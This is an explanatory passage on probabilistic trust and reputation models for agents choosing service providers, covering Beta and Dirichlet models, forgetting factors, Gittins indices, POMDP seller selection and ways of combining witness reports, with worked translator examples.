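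Both models use the same Beta distribution, whose standard deviation rises from 0.08 to 0.10 in this example. They differ in how they summarise it, and a chooser that keeps $r$ and $s$ can calculate either measure. Wang and Singh say that Jøsang offers no mathematical justification for his. But his measure, the share of weight that comes from the prior, is reasonable, and it separates some records that have almost the same certainty under theirs. The newcomer's three successes have a certainty of 0.47, and five successes and five failures have 0.46, but Jøsang's uncertainty is 0.40 for the first record and 0.17 for the second. A chooser that required a certainty of 0.5 would reject both providers, although it could learn much more from a few more jobs with the newcomer than with the provider with the mixed record.

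Evidence counts are also easier to recover from Jøsang's measure than from Wang and Singh's certainty. No formula is known for the latter, so Wang and Singh's algorithm searches for the number of outcomes that would produce a given certainty, halving the search interval at each step. TRAVOS, another model that uses the Beta distribution, measures confidence by the share of the distribution near its mean, according to *Explaining reputation assessments* (2020). The share within 0.1 of the mean is 0.99 for the veteran and 0.42 for the newcomer. Widening the range to 0.2 raises the newcomer's share to 0.87, so a confidence threshold means little until the designer has fixed the range.

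### Ratings with several grades

Many sites ask for one to five stars. Jøsang and Haller extend the Beta model to such scales with the Dirichlet distribution, which keeps a separate count for each grade. The expected probability that the next rating will be of grade $i$ is

$$S(i) = \frac{R(i) + C\,a(i)}{C + \sum_j R(j)} ,$$

where $R(i)$ is the number of past ratings at that grade, $a(i)$ is its base rate and $C$ is the weight of the prior, normally 2. A rating centre needs only these counts and a division. It never has to calculate the Dirichlet density itself, which has four dimensions for a five-grade scale and is practically impossible to draw.

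Jøsang and Haller compare a service that has received ten middle ratings with one that has received five of the lowest and five of the highest. With equal base rates, the first has a probability of 0.87 for the middle grade and 0.03 for each of the others. The second has 0.45 at each end and 0.03 for each grade in between. If the grades run evenly from 0 to 1, both services average 0.5. The Beta Reputation System also gives both the same record, (5, 5), because a middle rating adds half a point to each total.

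The choice of $C$ is a compromise between a uniform prior and a quick response to new ratings. A uniform prior over $k$ grades needs $C = k$. On a scale with 100 grades, a provider that had received the same grade 100 times would have only about a 50% chance of getting it again. Jøsang and Haller find that result counterintuitive and keep $C$ at 2, which gives 98%. But with five grades, this prior is no longer uniform and favours providers whose ratings nearly all fall on one or two grades. The Dirichlet model also ignores the order of the grades. A new five-star rating lowers the expected shares of four-star and one-star ratings by the same proportion, although a provider that earns five stars is more likely to earn four than one.

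The probabilities $S(i)$ form an outcome distribution, but they do not always show how much evidence supports them. A provider with no ratings and one with 200 ratings at each of five grades both have a probability of 0.2 for every grade, so an agent choosing a provider also needs the total number of ratings.

The same difficulty arises when agents pass on judgements as weights over a set of grades. An even spread could describe erratic work or a judge that knows very little, so an agent receiving it needs a count or some measure of strength to tell which. *On representation and aggregation of social evaluations* (Sabater-Mir and Paolucci, 2007) uses a set of basic requirements to examine how existing models represent and combine such judgements. It then makes two proposals for handling uncertainty in Repage, Sabater-Mir and Paolucci's own software module for managing reputation. Repage separates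 an agent's image of another agent, which is what the first agent itself believes, from the other agent's reputation, which is what agents say about it. A Repage evaluation spreads its weight over five grades from very bad to very good.

In *Evaluating Trustworthiness from Past Performances*, Ben-Naim and Prade summarise a set of grades between 0 and 1 by an interval. The interval starts as the range from the lowest grade to the highest, and clusters of grades then pull its ends inwards. For the grades 0, 0.4, 0.4, 1 and 1, the two at 0.4 raise the lower end to 0.13, while the upper end stays at 1. They point out that an interval, unlike a single number, shows how scattered the grades are.

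However, Ben-Naim and Prade's interval does not show how many grades it is based on. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the veteran's interval runs from 0.61 to 1, and the newcomer's is the single point 1. An interval from the Beta distribution would be much wider for the newcomer than for the veteran. To predict future grades, Ben-Naim and Prade therefore add a margin of error by merging their interval with the full range from 0 to 1.

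### Assumptions behind the narrow curve

The veteran's standard deviation of 0.04 is correct only if its success rate is fixed, its jobs succeed or fail independently, and it treats all customers alike.

The curve is too narrow when the outcomes of jobs depend on one another. Suppose the veteran's 98 jobs were 14 manuals of seven chapters each, and a manual's chapters always succeeded or failed together. The chooser would then have seen about 14 independent outcomes, and the standard deviation should be about 0.10. Jøsang and Ismail require the reports they combine to be independent; for example, nobody may count the same report twice. They do not correct for outcomes that share a cause.

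Wang and Singh defend the assumption of equal treatment with the example of an airline, whose service depends on its aircraft, lounges and staff training and is much the same for every coach passenger. A translator could easily treat some clients better than others. If the veteran did 78 of 80 jobs well for large clients and 1 of 18 for small ones, its pooled record would still be 79 good jobs and 19 bad ones. A small client that looked only at jobs for small clients would expect a 10% chance of success instead of 80%.

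Wang and Singh also distinguish markets where ratings are meant to change how agents behave from those where ratings only reveal which agents are good. Their model is for the second kind. They accept that agents in these markets may still respond to incentives, but expect them to do so slowly.

### Providers that change

Researchers have tried hardest to relax the assumption that an agent's success rate is fixed. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives the example of an agent that switches between a normal mode and a "do-not-disturb" mode. No single success rate describes this agent, however many outcomes the chooser collects.

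Forgetting makes the Beta model respond faster. In an example by ElSalamouny and colleagues, a provider has five successes and then a failure. Without forgetting, the failure lowers the expected success rate from 0.86 to 0.75. With a forgetting factor of 0.5, the failure lowers it from 0.75 to just under 0.50, because it counts slightly more than the five earlier successes together.

Forgetting can also increase the chooser's uncertainty while barely changing its estimate. Jøsang and Haller apply the factor once per time period, whether or not any ratings arrive. Suppose the factor is 0.9 per month and the veteran takes no jobs for a year. Its evidence counts shrink from (79, 19) to about (22.3, 5.4). The share of good outcomes is still 0.81, and the posterior mean falls only from 0.80 to 0.79, because the prior now has slightly more influence. But the standard deviation nearly doubles, from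 0.04 to 0.07. If the base rate equaled the veteran's share of good outcomes, the mean would not change. A chooser that kept only the mean would see almost no difference between a record that ended last week and one that ended a year ago. In the original Beta Reputation System, the counts fade only when a new rating arrives, so an inactive veteran would keep its narrow distribution indefinitely.

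When the chooser applies the factor at every outcome, forgetting also limits how much evidence it can hold. The total weight of the record cannot exceed $1/(1-\delta)$, which is ten outcomes when $\delta$ is 0.9 and two when it is 0.5. With a factor of 0.9 and failures spread evenly through its record, the veteran's 98 jobs count as about ten. Its mean falls to 0.76 and its standard deviation rises to 0.12. The newcomer's mean is then 0.79 and its standard deviation 0.17, so the veteran has lost most of its advantage in evidence. This is sensible if providers change every ten jobs or so, but otherwise it discards useful evidence.

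The chooser therefore needs to know how fast providers change. ElSalamouny and colleagues quote Buchegger's suggestion to set $\delta$ to $1 - 1/m$, where $m$ is roughly the number of outcomes over which behaviour stays the same, but they note that nobody says how to estimate $m$. Some models have no forgetting factor. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (2018) contrasts one of these, TRAVOS, with the Personalized Trust Model, which adds a forgetting factor for older ratings from third parties.

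ElSalamouny, Sassone and Nielsen prefer to account for changes in a provider's behaviour from the start, and they built a trust model that does this with a hidden Markov model. In such a model, a provider is always in one of several states, each with its own success rate, and may switch state between jobs. The chooser sees the outcomes but not the states. After each outcome, it uses Bayes' rule to revise the probability of each state, then applies the switching probabilities to predict the outcome of the next job.

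In one example from the 2009 paper, a good state has a 1% chance of ending after each job, and a bad state produces failures 95% of the time. Suppose also that the good state produces successes 95% of the time and the bad state has a 25% chance of ending after each job. After a long run of successes followed by failures, the expected success rates are as follows.

| Failures in a row | Beta with forgetting factor 0.9 | Hidden Markov model |
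|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Both models react similarly to the first failure, which could be bad luck. Two failures in a row are very unlikely in the good state, so under the hidden Markov model the provider has probably switched states. The Beta model has no second state, so its average just falls. ElSalamouny and colleagues derived a formula for the error that a Beta model with forgetting makes when a hidden Markov model describes the provider correctly. They found that the error depends strongly on how stable the provider's states are.

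The hidden Markov model's advantage here depends on knowing the states. *EER* (2020), a paper on ranking experts within a company, objects that designers must fix the number of states in advance and that everyday users will find the model harder to interpret than a two-parameter Beta distribution. It also criticises the model's assumption that a provider's chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long it has been there. Even a two-state model needs two success rates and two switching probabilities, and the newcomer's three successes are far too few to estimate them. If the chooser fits these four numbers and then treats them as known, it gets a probability distribution for the next job's outcome but ignores its uncertainty about the model itself.

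Wang and colleagues keep the Beta distribution and let the record itself set the discount. Their chooser treats its own past record as if it were a witness that had predicted the latest batch of outcomes. If $\alpha$ is the share of good outcomes in the new batch, and $m$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of the reliability distribution from the old record, the accuracy of the prediction is

$$q = 1 - \sqrt{(\alpha - m)^2 + V} .$$

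The chooser keeps a second pair of counts for how well past behavior has predicted present behavior, starting at 0.9 good and 0.1 bad. Each comparison adds $q$ to the good count and $1-q$ to the bad one, after multiplying both amounts by the certainties of the old record and the new batch. The good count's share of the total is the discount factor for the old evidence.

If the veteran's next ten jobs include eight successes, $q$ is 0.96 and the discount factor is 0.92. If they include only two, $q$ is 0.40 and the factor falls to 0.75. In the second case, the chooser shrinks the old counts by a quarter and adds the new ones, which gives a mean of 0.73. A second equally bad batch would lower the factor further. The designer doesn't have to set the factor by hand, but does have to choose the starting counts, here 0.9 and 0.1, which affect how quickly the factor reacts.

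A change in behaviour also lowers the certainty of the result, because the chooser keeps less old evidence and what remains conflicts with the new. But discounting only determines how much past evidence the chooser keeps. Wang and colleagues describe a restaurant with experienced waiters at dinner and novices at lunch. Recent dinners there are a poor guide to tomorrow's lunch, so a customer would learn more by keeping separate counts for the two meals than by discounting old visits faster.

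## When does the extra information change which partner an agent should choose?

An agent that keeps Beta(80, 20) for the veteran and Beta(4, 1) for the newcomer has more information than one that keeps 0.80 for each. The extra information cannot help it choose between them if it needs only one document translated and will never return to the market.

### One job with two possible results

Let a good translation be worth $G$ to the chooser and a bad one $B$. A provider with a true success rate of $x$ then gives an expected payoff of $xG + (1-x)B$. The chooser doesn't know $x$, so it averages over the reliability distribution:

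$$\int_0^1 \left[ xG + (1-x)B \right] f(x)\, dx = mG + (1-m)B ,$$

where $m$ is the posterior mean. The payoff changes in a straight line with $x$, so averaging over every possible $x$ gives the same result as using the average $x$. The width of the distribution drops out. If a good translation is worth 100 and a bad one costs 200, each translator is worth 0.80 × 100 − 0.20 × 200 = 40, and the chooser may as well toss a coin.

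Risk aversion doesn't break the tie. A cautious agent may count a bad translation as worse than −200, but with only two possible results, it does so for both providers.

Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, first presented in 1987, generalizes this argument to any finite set of actions and outcomes. Someone unsure which of several probability functions is correct will make the same decision using their average as using the full set. If that person's betting odds differed from the average, another bettor could exploit the difference. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, gives the example of a coin minted in a crooked gambler's basement. Someone who must bet on the next toss, with no idea which way the coin might be biased, can only bet as though it were fair.

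For a single job, the posterior mean is enough even when choosers have different stakes. Hiring beats doing nothing when $m$ exceeds $-B/(G-B)$. That threshold is 0.67 for a chooser that would lose 200 and 0.90 for one that would lose 900, so only the first hires a provider with a posterior mean of 0.80.

The raw success ratio lacks this property. It gives the newcomer 3/3, or 1.00, and so an expected payoff of 100 instead of 40. A chooser that treated this ratio as a probability would hire the newcomer however much a failure cost. It would also prefer a provider with a single good job to the veteran, although that provider's posterior mean is only 0.67. The argument for using a single score therefore applies only to the posterior mean, which the chooser calculates from the success and failure counts and a prior.

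### Dealing with a provider again

Suppose the chooser has two documents and will see how the first job went before it awards the second. If it hires the newcomer first, it expects 0.80 successes from that job. A success raises the newcomer's mean to 0.833, and the chooser hires it again. A failure lowers the mean to 0.667, and the chooser turns to the veteran. Over both rounds it expects

$$0.80 + (0.80 \times 0.833) + (0.20 \times 0.80) = 1.627 \text{ successes.}$$

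If it hires the veteran first, a success raises the veteran's mean to 0.802, so the chooser stays. A failure lowers it to 0.792, so the chooser switches to the newcomer. It then expects

$$0.80 + (0.80 \times 0.802) + (0.20 \times 0.80) = 1.602 \text{ successes.}$$

The newcomer is the better first choice, although both providers are equally likely to do the first job well. The value of information is what a chooser gains in later decisions from what it learns now. Here it is 0.027 successes for the newcomer and 0.002 for the veteran, because one more job with the veteran hardly changes the chooser's estimate.

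These amounts are small because only one later decision can benefit. If the chooser knew the newcomer's true success rate and could always fall back on a veteran that succeeds 80% of the time, it would expect 0.866 successes per job. Over 100 jobs, that is up to 6.6 extra successes, minus any lost while learning that rate.

An agent that always hires the provider with the highest mean can miss this gain permanently. If the newcomer fails its next job, the agent will not hire it again unless the veteran's mean falls below 0.67, even though there is still a 26% chance that the newcomer's true rate is above 0.80.

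In 1933, William Thompson proposed a simple remedy now called Thompson sampling. For every job, the chooser draws one random value from each provider's reliability distribution and hires the provider with the highest draw. The newcomer's draw beats the veteran's 58% of the time. If the newcomer failed once more, that would fall to 26%. Each provider gets work in proportion to the chance that it is the best, so the chooser experiments less as evidence accumulates. The method requires no planning, but it doesn't account for how many jobs remain. On the last job, the chooser would still give the newcomer that 26% chance, although it could no longer use what it learned.

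The Gittins index does take the future into account. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, defines it by comparing an uncertain provider with an imaginary safe one that succeeds at a known rate $\lambda$. The index is the $\lambda$ at which the chooser would be indifferent between starting with one and starting with the other. For a provider with $r$ successes and $s$ failures, let $V$ be the most that the chooser can gain by trying it instead of hiring the safe provider for ever:

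$$V(r,s) = \max \left\{ m - \lambda + \gamma \left[ m\, V(r+1, s) + (1-m)\, V(r, s+1) \right],\; 0 \right\} .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much the next job counts compared with this one. A factor of 0.75 has the same effect as a 25% chance after each job that there will be no more jobs. The zero stands for giving up on the uncertain provider. The index is the smallest $\lambda$ at which $V$ is zero.

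With $\gamma = 0.75$, the index is about 0.84 for the newcomer and 0.803 for the veteran. The part above 0.80 is a bonus for what the chooser may learn, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates. *Gittens Index* (2019) reproduces some values from the paper that introduced the method. The index is 0.621 for Beta(1, 1), 0.576 for Beta(2, 2) and 0.555 for Beta(3, 3), although all three distributions have a mean of 0.5.

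To find an index, Edwards's program tries a value of $\lambda$, works backwards from a distant job to check whether $V$ is positive, then halves the range of possible $\lambda$ and repeats. With a horizon of 200 jobs, the program took just over four minutes to calculate 5,151 indices, one for every record that can arise from one prior within 100 jobs. An agent could store these indices in a table and look them up.

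Always hiring the provider with the highest index maximises the expected discounted total if the chooser hires one provider at a time, the providers' success rates are fixed and unrelated, and the discount factor never changes. Scully and Terenin (2025) point out in *The Gittins Index* that the method solves only a limited range of problems exactly.

An agent can have the evidence it needs for this reasoning and still not use it. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked language models to delegate arithmetic questions to one of two peers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. Before each of 50 rounds, the model saw each peer's past performance and how often it had chosen that peer. Over 30 runs, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. A standard algorithm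 that adds a bonus for little-tried peers mostly ended up with the better one.

Some wrong choices are unavoidable in this test, because even after 25 questions to each peer, the worse one would have the better record about 20% of the time. The models' mistake was to stop checking. In larger experiments, Choi and colleagues explicitly told models to balance trying new peers against using good ones, but this often worked less well than choosing at random. In their own method, an algorithm with an uncertainty bonus, rather than the language model, chooses the peer.

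### Several jobs at once

An agent that must award all three jobs at once cannot switch translators after a failure. It expects 2.4 successes from either translator, but the chances of particular results differ between the two.

| Result of three jobs | Veteran | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| At least two successes | 89.3% | 85.7% |
| Three successes | 51.6% | 57.1% |

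The probability that all three jobs fail is 0.9% for the veteran and 2.9% for the newcomer. For a success rate of $x$, that probability is $(1-x)^3$. Because this is not linear in $x$, averaging it over the possible rates no longer gives the same result as using the average rate. The newcomer may be a very poor translator, who would probably fail all three jobs, or an excellent one, who would probably succeed at all of them.

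An agent should therefore hire the veteran if it orders three versions of the same contract and needs only one to be good. If it orders three chapters of a manual and can't publish unless all of them are right, it should hire the newcomer.

The chooser can also split the work. With two jobs, the chance that both fail is 6.7% if the newcomer does both, 4.2% if the veteran does both, and 4.0% if each does one. Splitting gives the lowest chance because the chooser's uncertainty about one provider is independent of its uncertainty about the other. An agent that knew only the two posterior means could not calculate these differences.

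### Results with more than two grades

One provider always earns four stars, while another earns five stars 75% of the time and one star otherwise. Both average 4.0, and still would after 10,000 ratings each, when the chooser has almost no doubt left about either provider.

Suppose a chooser values a five-star translation at 100 and a four-star one at 80, and loses 100 from a one-star translation. The steady provider is worth 80 to this chooser, and the erratic one is worth 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 100 = 50. Another chooser is entering a translation prize, where only five-star work has any value. To this chooser, the steady provider is worth nothing and the erratic one is worth 0.75 × 100 = 75.

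When results are graded, a single score leaves out the outcome distribution. An agent choosing a partner for one job doesn't also need the reliability distribution, because the proof for two results extends to several grades and the expected payoff depends only on the average probability of each grade. A five-star scale therefore takes four numbers, since the fifth probability follows from the others. The average rating is enough only if the agent values every extra star equally.

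### Checking before committing

A chooser can often learn something before it hires anyone. Suppose it can order a sample page, which is as likely to succeed as a full job, and a full job again brings a gain of 100 or a loss of 200. If the newcomer's page is good, hiring the newcomer is worth 50. If the page is bad, the chooser hires the veteran, who is worth 40. On average the chooser gets 48 instead of 40, so the page is worth 8. A sample page from the veteran is worth less than 0.5.

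A report from a truthful witness who has already given the newcomer ten jobs is worth more, about 16. If the newcomer did nine or ten of them well, the chooser hires the newcomer, and otherwise the chooser loses nothing by hiring the veteran. Knowing the newcomer's exact success rate would be worth about 20, so a report on ten jobs provides most of the possible gain.

Information has no value if it cannot change the decision for the better. Suppose the veteran has retired and the alternative to hiring the newcomer is to leave the document untranslated, which is worth 0. After a bad sample page, hiring the newcomer would also be worth 0, so the page cannot improve the decision and the chooser has no reason to pay for it.

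Pearl discusses a similar medical case, taken from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A specialist puts a new patient's chance of stomach cancer at 10%, because that is the usual rate at the clinic, and wants to ask many questions before deciding what to do. Afterwards the estimate may still be 10%, but the specialist may now reasonably order an endoscopy, since more questions would hardly change it. Pearl then imagines a patient who refuses to answer. The specialist is no surer about this patient than about any other new patient, but has no answers to wait for. An agent choosing a partner likewise has to consider both how uncertain it is and whether it can reduce that uncertainty.

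An insurer that held the same beliefs and priced policies at the expected loss would charge 60 for 300 of cover against a single bad job, whichever translator did it. For a policy that paid 10,000 if all three jobs in a batch failed, it would charge about 90 for the veteran and 286 for the newcomer.

### Avoiding unknown odds

Many people avoid unknown odds even in a single bet. Daniel Ellsberg described the pattern in 1961 with two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer the known urn whether they are betting on red or on black. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn fits both preferences, because red and black cannot both have less than an even chance.

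A chooser with this attitude would hire the veteran for a one-off job, and might do so even if the veteran's mean were 0.77. If the chooser's prior is right, hiring the veteran at 0.77 is a mistake, because 80% of newcomers with three good jobs and no bad ones would do the next job well. Over 100 unrelated jobs, hiring 77% veterans instead of these newcomers would produce about three fewer successes. The loss would be larger in repeated dealings, because the chooser would never find out which newcomers are excellent.

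The attitude is easier to defend when the chooser is unsure of its prior. With the Beta(2, 2) prior, the newcomer's mean is only 0.71, against 0.79 for the veteran. A chooser that doesn't know which prior is right, and wants the best result in the worse case, has a reason to hire the veteran. The offer itself may also be a reason for caution. If the gambler who minted Pearl's coin also picks which side to bet on, nobody should treat the coin as fair. Similarly, the newcomer may have picked three easy jobs to start with. But a chooser that suspects this should lower its estimate of the newcomer's success rate, which is different from penalising every wide distribution.

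Avoiding uncertainty for its own sake is probably irrational for an agent that makes thousands of small purchases and can check its prior against the results, but it seems a reasonable precaution for an agent making one large purchase with a guessed prior.

### Planning with many providers and witnesses

The Gittins index evaluates each provider separately. A chooser can't do this if it hires several providers for the same task, or if a witness's report changes the chooser's opinion of both the provider and the witness.

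Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Untrustworthy Service Providers*, set out the exact solution for a chooser that may hire any group of providers in each round. If $b$ stands for its beliefs about all of them and $a$ for the group it hires,

$$Q(a, b) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R + \gamma V(b') \right], \qquad V(b) = \max_a Q(a, b) .$$

$R$ is the immediate reward, and $b'$ is the chooser's beliefs after it sees the result. $V(b')$ already includes the value of information, because better-informed beliefs lead to better choices later. A chooser that could solve these equations would explore exactly as much as is worthwhile.

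An agent usually can't solve the problem of which partners to choose over a series of jobs, because there are too many possible beliefs. With only two providers and results that are either good or bad, 100 jobs can produce 176,851 different combinations of good and bad counts for each provider. With ten providers, the number is about 5 × 10²¹. The agent also has to consider the $2^n$ possible groups that can be formed from $n$ providers.

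Teacy and colleagues therefore approximate the value of information by calculating what the chooser would gain if hiring a provider revealed its reliability completely. The program draws possible reliabilities from the chooser's beliefs and checks, for each draw, whether knowing it would change the choice. It then adds the average gain to the expected immediate payoff. For the two translators, this bonus is 0.066 for the newcomer and 0.016 for the veteran, so the newcomer leads by 0.866 to 0.816. The approximation overstates the newcomer's bonus, which was only 0.027 in the two-round example, because one job does not reveal reliability completely, but it still ranks the two translators correctly.

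The program ranks providers individually and then considers only the best one, the best two, and so on, which avoids checking every group. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of providers. Planning even one step ahead with 60 competitors would have taken about three times as long as the rules of the test competition allowed.

That competition was the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed, in which agents appraise paintings for clients and can buy opinions from one another. Teacy and colleagues added 40 sources of opinions, of which only five were very accurate. Their agent earned over 1.6 times as much as any finalist from the two previous competitions. Keeping a distribution was of little use to another agent, which had the same beliefs and reward function but considered only the next payoff and ignored the value of information. It came tenth out of eleven. The advantage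 also depended on good sources being rare, since the previous champion did about as well as their agent when there were as many very accurate sources as mediocre ones.

*Sequential Decision Making in Repeated Coalition Formation under Uncertainty* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2008) addresses a related problem, in which agents must agree on how to divide their earnings before they know what their partners can do.

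*A POMDP Based Approach to Optimally Select Sellers in Electronic Marketplaces* (Irissappane, Oliehoek and Zhang, 2014) presents SALE, a model for deciding when to pay for advice. The buyer knows neither which sellers are good nor which witnesses are honest. It can ask a witness about a seller, ask a witness about another witness, buy, or walk away, and each question costs money. SALE treats this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a decision-maker cannot see the true state of the world, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and revises those probabilities after every observation. The solution is a plan that gives the best action for every set of probabilities the buyer might hold.

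In one example, a buyer faces one seller and two witnesses, and starts with even odds on everything. It asks the witnesses about each other four times. If every answer is favourable, the buyer puts the chance that both are honest at 60% and that both are liars at 40%. It then asks one of them about the seller. A good report raises the buyer's estimate that the seller is good from 50% to 63%, and the buyer buys. The calculation treats each answer as new evidence even when the same witness has already answered the same question. This seems too generous, since a real witness would probably repeat itself.

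In tests with a single purchase and mostly honest witnesses, TRAVOS judged every seller correctly and SALE did not. But TRAVOS paid for every witness's opinion, and Irissappane and colleagues found that SALE finished with more money. SALE carries its beliefs over to the next purchase, but it plans only for the current one, so it doesn't account for the value of what the buyer will learn from a purchase about later sellers or witnesses.

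The computation grows quickly because each additional seller or witness at least doubles the number of states. Solving a POMDP exactly is PSPACE-complete, so in practice exact solutions are feasible only for tiny markets. SALE uses an approximate solver that takes advantage of each answer depending on only a few of the unknown qualities. With two sellers, solving took 9.6 seconds for two witnesses and 3,170 seconds for ten.

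Irissappane, Oliehoek and Zhang (2015), in *Scaling POMDPs For Selecting Sellers in E-markets*, extended the approach to 100 agents, with 2¹⁰⁰ states and 7,941 possible actions. Their program splits the market at random into many small, overlapping problems, each with one seller and four witnesses. Each problem yields a recommended action and its expected value, and the program combines these in a weighted vote. The problems share one set of beliefs, simplified by treating the agents' qualities as independent. Planning takes 22 seconds whatever the size of the market, because the problems all have the same structure and the program can solve one and reuse the plan.

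The program earned an average of 72 per purchase in a market of 100 agents when each small problem had seven agents instead of five. The original SALE earned at most 65, in a market of ten. More witnesses therefore helped the buyer even though it planned less precisely. These markets were simulated, though, and the buyer knew in advance how often honest and dishonest witnesses tell the truth, which a real buyer would also have to estimate.

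### One number for one decision

All of these methods give each option a single value and choose the highest. A single number can therefore be enough for one specific decision with one set of stakes, even when the decision involves learning, because a Gittins index includes the value of information. But agents that face different decisions need different numbers.

A third translator has two good jobs and no bad ones. For a one-off job, this translator's mean of 0.75 is below the veteran's 0.80. For a returning customer with a discount factor of 0.75, the table in *Gittens Index* gives the new translator an index of 0.806, slightly above the veteran's 0.803. Returning customers would therefore be led to the wrong translator if a marketplace published only the means, as would one-off customers if it published only the indices.

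The same difficulty arises when tasks differ. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* argues that if agents specialise, sending every task to the agent with the highest overall score wastes their specialised skills. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats reputation as a public record and trust as a private threshold that each delegator sets for the task, so an agent with a high reputation may still fall short for a high-stakes job. Private thresholds are enough when choosers differ only in how much they would lose from one bad result, but they do not help the customer who needs all three chapters or the one entering a translation prize. Each needs a probability that cannot be calculated from the published mean alone.

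## What happens to uncertainty when agents pass trust information to each other?

A chooser that has never hired a particular translator asks two witnesses about it. One has given the translator a single job, which went well. The other has given it 100 jobs, of which 60 went well. If the witnesses send their success ratios, the chooser receives 1.00 and 0.60, which average 0.80. If they send counts, the chooser can add them to get 61 successes in 101 jobs, or about 0.60.

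### Averaging scores and pooling counts

Taylor and colleagues call the first method a sum of functions, because the chooser computes an expected value from each opinion and then combines the results. They call the second a sum of parameters. Most of the gap between 0.80 and 0.60 comes from using raw ratios. With a uniform prior, the witnesses' posterior means are 0.67 and 0.60, and the average is 0.63. But one job still influences that average as much as 100 jobs do, and the chooser can't correct this because neither score includes the number of jobs behind it.

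Averaging also prevents evidence from accumulating. Suppose ten witnesses have each given the newcomer three jobs, all of which went well. Each has a posterior mean of 0.80, so the average is 0.80, and it would be the same with a thousand such witnesses. Pooling the ten witnesses' counts gives 30 successes and no failures, which raises the posterior mean to 0.97.

A chooser can make the same mistake with distributions. If the ten witnesses each send Beta(4, 1) and the chooser adds up the parameters, it gets Beta(40, 10), with a mean of 0.80, because it has counted the uniform prior ten times. It should add only the counts and apply its own prior once. Taylor and colleagues' formula adds the parameters and then divides by the number of opinions, which would reduce the 30 good jobs to about three.

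*A Trust and Reputation Model for Agent-Based Virtual Organisations* (Patel, 2007) describes TRAVOS, a trust model that adds the reported counts without dividing. Patel notes that the result is the same as if the chooser had seen all the jobs itself, provided the translator treats every customer alike and the witnesses report truthfully.

One false report can greatly distort the pooled estimate if the second condition fails. In Patel's example, three witnesses report 7 successes and 2 failures, 4 and 2, and 6 and 1. The pooled mean is 0.75, and the chooser's confidence in it is also 0.75. If the third witness competes with the provider and instead reports 4 successes and 75 failures, the mean falls to 0.17 and the confidence rises to 0.99. If the chooser averaged the three posterior means, the lie would lower the result only from 0.71 to 0.47. A chooser that pools counts therefore has more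 need to judge its witnesses than one that averages means.

### Discounting a witness's report

The simplest way to allow for an unreliable witness is to multiply two trust scores. Hang, Wang and Singh (2008), in *Operators for Propagating Trust and their Evaluation in Social Networks*, attribute this approach to the earliest work on passing trust along a chain. If Alice trusts Bob at 0.8 and Bob trusts Charlie at 0.7, Alice trusts Charlie at 0.56. But if Alice trusts Bob at only 0.1 and Bob trusts Charlie at 0.9, the product is 0.09. This makes Charlie look very untrustworthy, although Alice has learned only that someone she distrusts trusts him. Hang and colleagues argue that she should be uncertain about Charlie, and that a single number cannot express this uncertainty.

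Opinions in subjective logic can. Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, set out Jøsang's discounting rule. If the chooser's belief in the witness is $b_w$, and the witness's opinion of the provider is $(b, d, u)$, the chooser's own opinion of the provider becomes

$$\left( b_w b,\;\; b_w d,\;\; 1 - b_w b - b_w d \right).$$

Whatever belief and disbelief the chooser does not accept becomes uncertainty.

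Suppose a witness has given the chooser eight accurate reports and two inaccurate ones, so the chooser's belief in the witness is 8/12, or 0.67. The witness reports the veteran's record, an opinion of (0.79, 0.19, 0.02). After discounting, belief is 0.53, disbelief 0.13 and uncertainty 0.35. With a base rate of 0.5, the score falls from 0.80 to 0.70. If the witness instead reports the newcomer's three successes, discounting changes the opinion from (0.60, 0, 0.40) to (0.40, 0, 0.60), and the score is again 0.70.

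The veteran and the newcomer remain tied, but most of the veteran's evidence is lost. Converted back to counts, the discounted opinion of the veteran equals about 3.8 jobs of evidence instead of 98, and that of the newcomer equals 1.3 instead of three. A discounted opinion from this witness can never represent more than four jobs, however many the witness reports.

Wang and Singh (2006), in *Trust Representation and Aggregation in a Distributed Agent System*, defined a similar operator called concatenation. The formula that Wang and colleagues give for it multiplies the same terms as Jøsang's. The results differ because Wang and Singh derive belief from their own measure of certainty, which also falls when the evidence conflicts. By that measure, the chooser's belief in the witness is only about 0.42, and the certainty of the discounted report on the veteran is about 0.33, roughly the certainty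 that three good jobs and one bad one would give.

Hang and colleagues later multiplied the counts by the chooser's belief in the witness instead. If that belief is 0.67, the chooser accepts 67% of the reported successes and failures. The veteran's record becomes 52.7 successes and 12.7 failures, with a mean of 0.80, and the newcomer's becomes two successes, with a mean of 0.75. The veteran now ranks first, because its record is long enough that losing a third of the evidence doesn't move its mean much towards the prior.

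All these rules require an estimate of how well the witness reports, which may have little to do with how well it does other work. Subjective logic therefore separates functional trust (trust in an agent's ability to do a job) from referral trust (trust in its recommendations). Hang and colleagues give the example of an IT specialist who recommends a plumber. EigenTrust uses the same value for both kinds of trust.

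### Learning how a witness reports

In TRAVOS, a chooser consults witnesses only when its own experience gives it too little confidence. Confidence is the share of the chooser's reliability distribution that lies near the mean. If the required confidence is 0.95, a chooser with direct experience of the veteran's 98 jobs (confidence 0.99) doesn't consult witnesses, but one with experience of only the newcomer's three jobs (0.42) does.

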